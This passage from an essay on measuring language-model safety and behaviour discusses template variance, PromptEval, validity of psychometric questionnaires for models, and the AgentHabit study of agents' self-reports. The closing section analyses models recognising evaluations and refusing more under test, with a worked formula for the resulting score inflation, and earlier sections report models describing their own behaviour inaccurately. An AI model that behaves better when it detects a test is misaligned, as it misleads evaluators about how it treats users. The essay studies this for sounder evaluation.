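| 40 | 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0053 | 0.094 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0005 | 0.064 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0053 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.030 |

Using ten times as many items in one template reduces the standard error by only a third. Even with unlimited items, it can't fall below 0.06, because every answer shares the same template. Spreading 400 items over ten templates uses the same number of queries as putting them all in one, and more than halves the error. With only 40 items, the choice of items causes most of the error, so extra templates help less.

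The calculation assumes that the items are a random sample from a large bank and that the templates are a random sample of all acceptable templates. It also assumes that answers are independent except for the effect of a shared template, and that the target is the average over templates. Ten templates written by the same person may be too similar to count as a random sample.

The value of 0.06 is an illustration, and the right value depends on the test. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Within a typical subject, the best and worst templates differed by around 10 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.02. With that value, a score from 400 items in one template would have a standard error of 0.030. Averaged over all subjects, the differences were smaller, and Llama 3 70B came first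 with every template. But the researchers also cite earlier work that found differences of up to 76 points on some tasks. An evaluator needs to measure how much the template affects refusals before deciding how many templates to use.

Giving every model the same template cancels the template effect out of a comparison only if the effect is the same for both models, and Maia Polo and colleagues found no consistent template preferences across models. If the effects are unrelated and τ is 0.06, the template adds a standard error of 0.085 to the difference between two models. Successive versions of one model are probably more alike, so a fixed template should cause fewer problems in weekly tests.

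### Why adaptive tests are more exposed

An adaptive test favours items that the model has about an even chance of passing, and answers to those items change most easily when the question is repeated or reworded. Two independent answers to the same item disagree half the time when the pass probability is 0.5, but only 9.5% of the time when it is 0.95. A template that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a safe answer raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 95% chance only to 97%.

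Fisher information already allows for random disagreement between answers, but a template that moves many borderline answers in the same direction biases the estimate. Suppose the evaluator calibrated the items in one template and gives the test in another that makes every item harder by 0.5 on the trait scale. A model with a true θ of 1 will then answer like a model with a θ of 0.5. After 40 well-matched items with a discrimination of 1.5, the reported standard error is about 0.21. The 95% range therefore runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which excludes the true value, and asking more items would narrow the range without correcting the bias.

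A test with randomly chosen items, scored with the same item properties, would make the same mistake, but its range would usually be wider. An adaptive test also uses the outdated difficulties to choose items. If the new template makes some items harder and others easier, those differences partly cancel in the estimate, but the program will still use queries on poorly matched items. Replaying a single recorded answer to each item can't reveal these problems, because the template never changes.

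The evaluator can reduce the problem by calibrating in several templates. Running 100 models on 5,000 items in all ten templates would take 5 million answers. Assigning a random template to each combination of model and item keeps the total at 500,000. The resulting curves will probably be less steep, because the wording now makes each answer less predictable. The standard errors will therefore be larger and more realistic. The program should also choose a template at random for each item during the adaptive test.

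### Estimating scores across templates

Spreading items over templates estimates the average score well but the scores of the best and worst templates poorly. With 400 queries over 100 templates, each template gets four answers, and its score has a standard error of 0.23. The lowest of the 100 scores will look very bad even if all the templates are equally good.

Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, reduces this noise by pooling the answers. It gives a model's probability of passing an item in a particular template as

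P = σ(t − b),

where b is the item's difficulty and t describes how favourable the template is. This is a Rasch model with templates in place of respondents, and the evaluator fits it separately for each language model. The procedure is:

1. Choose combinations of items and templates so that each template gets about the same number of items and each item appears in about the same number of templates.
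2. Ask the model only those combinations, and score the answers.
3. Fit t and b to the answers. To help with this, PromptEval can use features of the template's text, such as line breaks and colons, or a numerical representation of its meaning.
4. Predict the missing answers, and combine them with the observed ones to get a score for each template.
5. Sort the scores to find the median template, the worst 5% and so on.

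The researchers tested PromptEval on MMLU and two other capability benchmarks, with between 100 and 259 templates and budgets of 200 to 1,600 answers per task. Even the simplest version estimated the spread of scores much better than averaging each template's answers separately. It usually needed only 200 answers to estimate the median accurately, but more to estimate the extremes. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the scores of 100 templates using about as many answers as running two templates in full.

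The formula assumes that a template helps or hinders every item in the same way. Schwager and colleagues found large interactions between parts of the prompt, so this assumption may fail. An evaluator should therefore check some predictions against real answers. PromptEval's developers also leave open the question of how to choose templates.

They also tried the method on judges, using 100 prompts to tell GPT-4o mini how to compare answers. The ranking of four similar models changed with 36% of the prompts. A safety test that uses a language model as its judge therefore also needs to measure the effect of the judge's template, and using more templates for the tested model won't reduce that effect.

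Later work has done more to broaden the question than to reduce the number of evaluations needed. Schwager and colleagues compare several parts of the prompt with the trait the prompt is meant to measure, and Brom and colleagues vary prompt style and repetition together. Neither method is designed to find the best and worst templates from few evaluations. A natural next step would be to add PromptEval's template term to an adaptive safety test, so that it estimates the model's trait and the effect of wording together.

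### A reporting protocol and its cost

Lin recommends reporting the provider, model version, query dates, sampling settings and exact prompts, and keeping the raw answers. Safety evaluators should also report the judge and its prompt. Lin also warns against treating related answers as independent. An evaluator makes this mistake by calculating a standard error from 400 answers without accounting for the template they share.

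The following plan measures each source of instability for one model and one trait. It uses ten templates, a new conversation for every query and the sampling settings that users get.

| Step | What it measures | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 400 items once, 40 in each template | Average score | 400 |
| Ask 40 of these items four more times in the same template | Random sampling | 160 |
| Ask those 40 items in the other nine templates | Equivalent rewording | 360 |
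| Ask 100 items again in a different framing, with the template unchanged | Framing | 100 |
| Repeat the 40 items a few weeks later | Changes in serving | 40 |
| Total | | 1,060 |

The evaluator should report the framing result as a separate score and not average it with the others. They can estimate τ² by calculating the variance between the ten template averages and subtracting the part expected from randomness in the answers. Ten templates give only a rough estimate, so a result of 0.06 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.11. Rescoring the answers with a second judge requires no further queries to the tested model.

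The total is about a fifth of the size of the 5,000-item bank, or as many prompts as 21 weekly tests of 50. The evaluator doesn't have to repeat the experiment every week. A weekly test could use 40 items spread over the ten templates, keeping each item in the same template from week to week, and use the other ten prompts for repeats.

Even this plan would often miss a fall in safe answers from 90% to 86%. If repeated answers disagree only 2.8% of the time and templates affect both versions equally, the standard error of the change is 2.6 points when the fall is spread evenly over all items. The standard error rises to 4.1 points if 4% of items instead flip completely from safe to unsafe, because the test may by chance include too many or too few of those items. To detect the fall four times out of five, the evaluator would need about 140 items a week in the first case and about 325 in the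 second.

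## Comparisons of test profiles with behaviour in use

Even a test that detects every four-point fall in safe answers is of little use if the fall happens only on the test. To check this, researchers have to compare test scores with what models do when carrying out a task for someone. The comparisons so far suggest that questionnaires and multiple-choice profiles predict behaviour poorly, although some of the measures of behaviour also have problems.

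### What would make a profile valid

Validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A questionnaire that works for people may not work for language models, because a new kind of respondent can change what the score means. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists five kinds of evidence that psychologists use. Here is what each would involve for a test of refusals:

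| Evidence | Question for a refusal test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the kinds of harmful request that matter? |
| Response processes | Does the model refuse because a request is harmful, or because it contains a trigger word? |
| Internal structure | Do answers to different items go together as the supposed trait implies? |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores agree with other refusal tests, differ from unrelated measures and predict refusals elsewhere? |
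| Consequences | What happens when a developer releases or holds back a model because of its score? |

Suppose scores on a 50-item refusal test correlate at 0.8 with scores on another refusal test that uses a different format and judge. This is convergent evidence that both tests measure refusal. But if the scores also correlate at 0.8 with the length of the models' answers to harmless questions, the test may partly measure wordiness. A low correlation with answer length would be discriminant evidence, which shows that scores are unrelated to something the test shouldn't measure. Only predictive evidence, which compares scores with behaviour outside the test, can show whether a model refuses when a real user asks for something harmful.

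Reliability limits how strong these correlations can be. If a test has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, so it can hide a real relationship, but it is unlikely to explain a strong relationship in the wrong direction.

High reliability doesn't guarantee validity either. Suppose a model always picks the first option on the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, an eight-question test of attitudes to Black people. Its answers are the same every time, so the test is perfectly repeatable. But the model strongly agrees both that Black people have received less than they deserve and that they have received more. It scores 2.9 on a scale from 1 (least racist) to 4, but 2.1 if the evaluator reverses the order of the options. The score measures only the model's habit of picking the first option.

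In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave a psychometric scale to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. All its answers stayed the same when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, but all of them changed when the options were reversed. Rewording the questions changed about 60% of its answers, so it wasn't simply picking the option in the same position every time. An evaluator who had varied only the punctuation would have concluded that the test was perfectly reliable.

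### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models, from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, three established questionnaires. One has 22 statements about sexism, another is the eight-question racism scale, and the third has 30 items about moral values. The researchers put each item to each model in a separate prompt, with five runs in all. To reduce refusals, they wrote instructions that pressed the models to choose an option.

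The researchers measured reliability as the proportion of answers that stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter. Changing the final punctuation left at least 75% of answers the same for most models. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 144 people. Reversing the order of the options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, close to the roughly 17% it would have kept by choosing at random among the six options.

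This measure is strict because moving from "somewhat disagree" to "slightly disagree" counts as a changed answer even though it hardly affects the total score. But answers close to random can't support a profile, however consistency is measured. Jung and colleagues describe the overall reliability as moderate.

They then checked whether the scores were related as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models that scored higher on respect for authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations are in the expected direction, which the researchers treat as confirmation of convergent validity. With only 17 models, though, the 95%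 confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0 to 0.78, and the intervals for the other two include zero. The questionnaires also share a format, so a general tendency to agree or disagree could affect several scores at once.

To test ecological validity, meaning agreement with behaviour in realistic settings, the researchers gave the models a task for each questionnaire:

| Trait | Task | Measure of conduct | Range across models |
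|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph | How far the letters use gender-stereotyped words (1 means no difference) | 1.42 to 1.75 |
| Racism | Answer 200 requests for neighbourhood recommendations | How much better off the areas recommended to white users are than those recommended to Black users (0 means no difference) | 0.01 to 3.21 |
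| Morality | Give advice on 227 dilemmas about five moral values | Proportion of advice that supports the value at stake | 0.59 to 0.71 for fairness |

The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour in these tasks were all either negative or weakly positive. If the questionnaires were valid, models with higher scores should have shown more of the trait. For sexism and racism, the correlations were weakly to strongly negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave with more prejudice. (In the researchers' terms, 0.37 is weak and 0.47 is moderate.) Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model.

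Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety-trained responses that a request for a reference letter doesn't. The fixed answer options may also distort the results, since people mostly use models to produce free text.

### How much the mismatch proves

The study is good evidence against relying on these questionnaires, but it doesn't show that the scores are unrelated to conduct in general. The comparison covered only 16 models, leaving out one that couldn't follow the task instructions. With so few models, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Correlations are also harder to detect when models differ little in conduct, and on fairness the highest and lowest models differ by about five of the 43 dilemmas.

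English pronouns also skew the measure of sexism in the letters. The measure counts words from lists of stereotypes, and the published list of "communal" words, which are supposed to be stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Possessives therefore count as communal in a letter about a woman but not in one about a man. Suppose two 300-word letters, one for Kelly and one for Joseph, are identical except for the names and pronouns. Each uses the possessive ten times, "her" or "him" as an object four times, and eight other communal words. Kelly's letter then has 22 communal words and Joseph's has 12. The odds ratio for that category is 1.9, and the average over the five categories is 1.18, although the letters make the same claims about both people.

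Part of every model's sexism score may therefore come from grammar, and models that use more pronouns may look more sexist. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could remove the pronouns and recalculate the correlations without running the models again.

The housing task may partly measure knowledge, since a model can steer white users towards richer areas only if it has learned which areas are rich. The gap grew steadily with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and Gemma 3 1B showed almost no gap. Jung and colleagues observe that larger models tended to behave worse on this task while scoring better on the questionnaire. Larger models may have learned more about neighbourhoods and also be better at recognising offensive statements. Size alone could then produce a negative correlation between prejudice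 on the questionnaire and prejudice in the task, even if the two were positively related among models of the same size. Testing this properly would take many models of similar size.

Whatever the reason for the correlation, the questionnaires are still unsuitable for practical use. An evaluator who used them to choose the least biased model would probably have chosen badly on the housing task.

### Asking agents what they usually do

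In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from behaviour instead of human traits. Three of the researchers and three language models compared 408 records of agents at work and listed 23 ways the agents differed. These include whether an agent asks the user questions, when it searches the web, and how it responds to criticism. Each behaviour has three to five possible labels, plus one for cases where it doesn't apply.

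In the main study, released in September 2026, 18 models each did 86 everyday tasks three times. They could search the web, run code and ask questions of a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge model labelled the 4,644 resulting conversations. It agreed with the human majority 84% of the time on a sample that people had also labelled. A model's profile records how often it received each label.

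Collecting these profiles is expensive, so Song and colleagues also tried asking the models directly. Fourteen of the models answered one multiple-choice question about each behaviour ten times, with the options in different orders. The instructions were to report what the model usually does, not what an ideal assistant should do. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers. Agreement ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

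Most of this agreement came from answers that described what assistants in general tend to do, rather than the particular model answering. Each model's answers matched the behaviour of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time, only about two points less than they matched its own. Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception, since its answers matched its own behaviour 56.5% of the time and that of other models only 31.8%.

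The size of the mismatch depended on the behaviour. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Behaviour | Chosen in the questionnaire | Observed in the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when revising | 96% | 23% |
| Asks questions both before and after its first answer | 91% | 16% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |
| Uses the user's circumstances to shape the answer | 100% | 96% |
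| Presents a result without a visible check | 76% | 60% |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently across drafts | 68% | 27% |

Models claimed the behaviours in the first three rows more often than they showed them, and the same was true of the unflattering behaviours in the last two. A tendency to describe what a good assistant would do could explain the first three rows but not the last two. A simpler explanation for both is that a model answering the questionnaire has no record of its earlier tasks, so it has to rely on what its training taught it about assistants.

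Song and colleagues also compared the full distributions of answers and behaviour. On this measure the questionnaires did worse than random answers, with a similarity of 0.479 against 0.581. The match with the most common behaviour is a fairer test, because comparing distributions penalises models for giving the same answer each time, which is what a question about usual behaviour calls for. For example, if a model searches the web in 60% of tasks and correctly answers "I usually search" all ten times, the similarity is only 0.6. If it split its answers evenly between searching and not searching, the similarity would be 0.9.

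### Reading answer probabilities instead

In a supplementary check on four open models, Song and colleagues tried to read a profile from the models' probabilities. They showed each model the question without the options and calculated the probability the model assigned to the full description of each behaviour as a continuation. They averaged over the words so that long descriptions weren't at a disadvantage. The most probable description matched the most common observed behaviour 28.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the same models' multiple-choice answers.

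With three to five options per question, a single random guess would be right about 25% of the time, so the probabilities were barely better than guessing. (The 33.3% baseline for the questionnaires is higher because it allows ties among ten random answers.) The result also depended on averaging the log-probabilities. Adding them up instead led to the same description for only 30.4% of the questions. This fits the earlier evidence that option probabilities are sensitive to wording, and the check gives no reason to think that they give a more accurate profile than the answers do.

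### A short sample of behaviour

Erratic behaviour can't fully explain the mismatch, because the observed profiles were fairly stable. Song and colleagues built a profile from some of the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles from the remaining tasks. With 43 tasks, the closest match came from the same model 89.9% of the time. With only nine, it came from the same model 80.2% of the time and from the same family 98.9% of the time.

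A short behavioural test may therefore be a better way to save money than a questionnaire. Running nine tasks three times each produces 27 conversations, whereas the questionnaire required 230 answers per model. A conversation costs far more than a multiple-choice answer and also needs a simulated user and a judge, but it measures the behaviour the evaluator cares about. Nobody has yet tried choosing these tasks adaptively. The lower accuracy for individual models suggests that nine randomly chosen tasks would often fail to distinguish closely related models.

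The study also suggests caution about experiments on instructed models. Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour in each of the 23 categories. On average, this raised the behaviour's share of labels only from 3.6% to 23.0%. An instruction to use decorative symbols worked almost every time, but one to cite sources throughout raised the rate only from 4.1% to 6.6%. In the earlier experiments on instructed propensities, multiple-choice answers mostly followed the instructions closely. The contrast is only suggestive because the models and behaviours differed, but an instruction may change what a model selects on a test more easily than how it carries out a long task.

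AgentHabit does not closely match ordinary use. Its simulated users could ask for at most two revisions, and the researchers wrote the tasks with help from language models. The OpenAI test that continued real ChatGPT conversations was closer to ordinary use, and it correctly predicted the direction of most changes in behaviour.

### Whether human constructs transfer to models

Some researchers conclude from results like these that psychological constructs such as personality and values don't transfer to language models. The main evidence concerns how answers to test questions group together. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which models' answers didn't separate into the five personality traits found in people, and in which factors that another personality test was designed to measure seemed to be missing. It compares the problem to giving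 people a questionnaire from another culture without checking that the concepts mean the same thing to them. Lin cites models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. On this view, evaluators should design new tests for AI instead of adapting human ones.

Others accept human constructs if researchers validate them again for language models. Ye and colleagues use a word such as "personality" only for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that anything psychological underlies it. One study they cite found that larger, instruction-tuned models gave reliable personality scores. According to Jung and colleagues, the scores in that study were both reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. But the study's sample came from giving each model many personas, so the result may depend on which personas were chosen.

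The dual-validity framework, which Lin first posted in 2025, sets out what such validation should involve. It draws on psychometrics to establish what a score means and on causal inference to establish whether a study justifies its conclusion about cause and effect. Research on models often needs both because it uses the same answers as a measurement and as an experimental outcome. Suppose a new framing raises a model's score for risk aversion. The evaluator needs evidence that the score measures risk aversion and that the framing, rather than a longer prompt or an unannounced update to the model, caused the rise.

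The framework requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. If a model is only used to classify text, accuracy and robustness may be enough. Claims about the model's own behaviour also need evidence that the score measures the intended construct. Using a model to simulate people requires a match with human data, and using one to explain human thought requires evidence about its internal processes. A behaviour profile is a claim about the model's own behaviour, so describing a model as "cautious" requires evidence that it acts cautiously, but not that it feels caution.

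The questionnaire results help test both positions. The scores for sexism, racism and morality were correlated roughly as theory predicts, so a researcher who looked only at relations between tests could have declared them valid. Comparing the scores with conduct revealed the problem. Agreement between questionnaires is a weak substitute for that comparison, so validation can work as a safeguard only if it includes conduct.

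AgentHabit's results are hard to reconcile with the view that human constructs are the problem. Its 23 behaviours came from observing agents, not from human psychology, yet the models' answers about these behaviours matched what the models did only half the time. Replacing human concepts with ones designed for AI won't help much if the test still relies on models' descriptions of themselves.

Human concepts were less useful when judges applied them directly to behaviour. On 17 new tasks, Song and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two models by their labels. It was right 92.2% of the time with the AgentHabit behaviours and 72.8% with ten human values, where guessing would give 50%. Different judges also agreed much less about the values than about the AgentHabit behaviours (0.38 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison favours AgentHabit, because the researchers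 chose its categories to capture differences between agents, while the theory of human values was not meant to predict behaviour such as searching the web. Even so, the 72.8% accuracy suggests that human values capture something real about how models behave.

On balance, these results favour judging each construct, whatever its origin, by whether it predicts behaviour in use. The same standard applies to factor names such as "refusal strictness" and "truthfulness".

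### When a model recognises the test

A model might also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test, perhaps from seeing the items during training. Lin warns that personality questionnaires are widely available online, so a model may reproduce familiar associations instead of responding to the content. Jung and colleagues partly controlled for this by writing new versions of every item. But rewording doesn't stop a model from recognising the kind of question, since a statement about women being easily offended is still obviously about sexism.

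A model could also infer from the situation that someone is evaluating it, even if every item is new. The effect on a score depends on how often the model makes this inference and how much its behaviour changes when it does. If it recognises a proportion q of test prompts and mistakes a proportion m of ordinary prompts for tests, the test overstates its refusal rate by

(q − m)(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is its refusal rate on prompts it takes for tests and r₂ its rate on other prompts. This assumes that the prompts are otherwise equally hard to judge. If recognition doesn't change behaviour, r₁ equals r₂ and the bias is zero.

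Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests it classifies as tests and 75% of the rest. If it classifies 60% of test prompts and 5% of ordinary ones as tests, its test score will be 87%, which is 11 points above its refusal rate in ordinary use. Using more prompts of the same kind won't reduce this error. If a later version classifies 80% of the test prompts as tests, its score will rise to 91% without any improvement in how it treats users, and a rise of that size could hide a real fall of four points.

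The studies of questionnaires and agents don't supply values for this formula, because Jung and colleagues and Song and colleagues didn't measure whether the models noticed that they were being tested. If direct questions set off safety training, that could explain the questionnaire results even if the models didn't notice the test. The earlier experiment on instructed caution doesn't supply these values either, because its prompts told the models that they were being evaluated.

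The framing test suggested earlier, which presents the same requests inside and outside an apparent evaluation, would show whether the model's behaviour differs between the two. To measure how well the model recognises tests, researchers could also ask it whether each transcript came from one. They should ask in a separate conversation, because asking in the same one could make the model more likely to treat it as a test. Including transcripts of real conversations would show how often the model labels ordinary use as a test.

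A short set of reused items may make recognition more of a problem. This is an inference, since neither group of researchers varied how often the items had appeared in training data or been seen by the models' developers. Ten items that leak into training data make up 20% of a 50-item test but 0.2% of a 5,000-item bank. Weekly reuse also gives developers more chances to train on the items. Prompts designed to provoke rare behaviour are also likely to look less like ordinary requests.

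Adaptive selection could make this problem worse. If some models in the calibration cohort recognise an item and refuse it while others don't, the item may appear to discriminate well. The program would then choose it often, even though it partly measures recognition. But a short private test reveals fewer prompts than a long public one, so the problem comes more from reusing items than from the test's length.

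An evaluator can check whether a new version has learned the usual fifty items by also giving it fifty unused ones of the same kind and difficulty. A higher score on the usual items would suggest that it has. But with a pass rate of about 90%, the gap would have to be roughly 12 points to stand out from chance. The check also can't detect a model that recognises both sets as tests, so the evaluator would still need to compare scores with behaviour in use.
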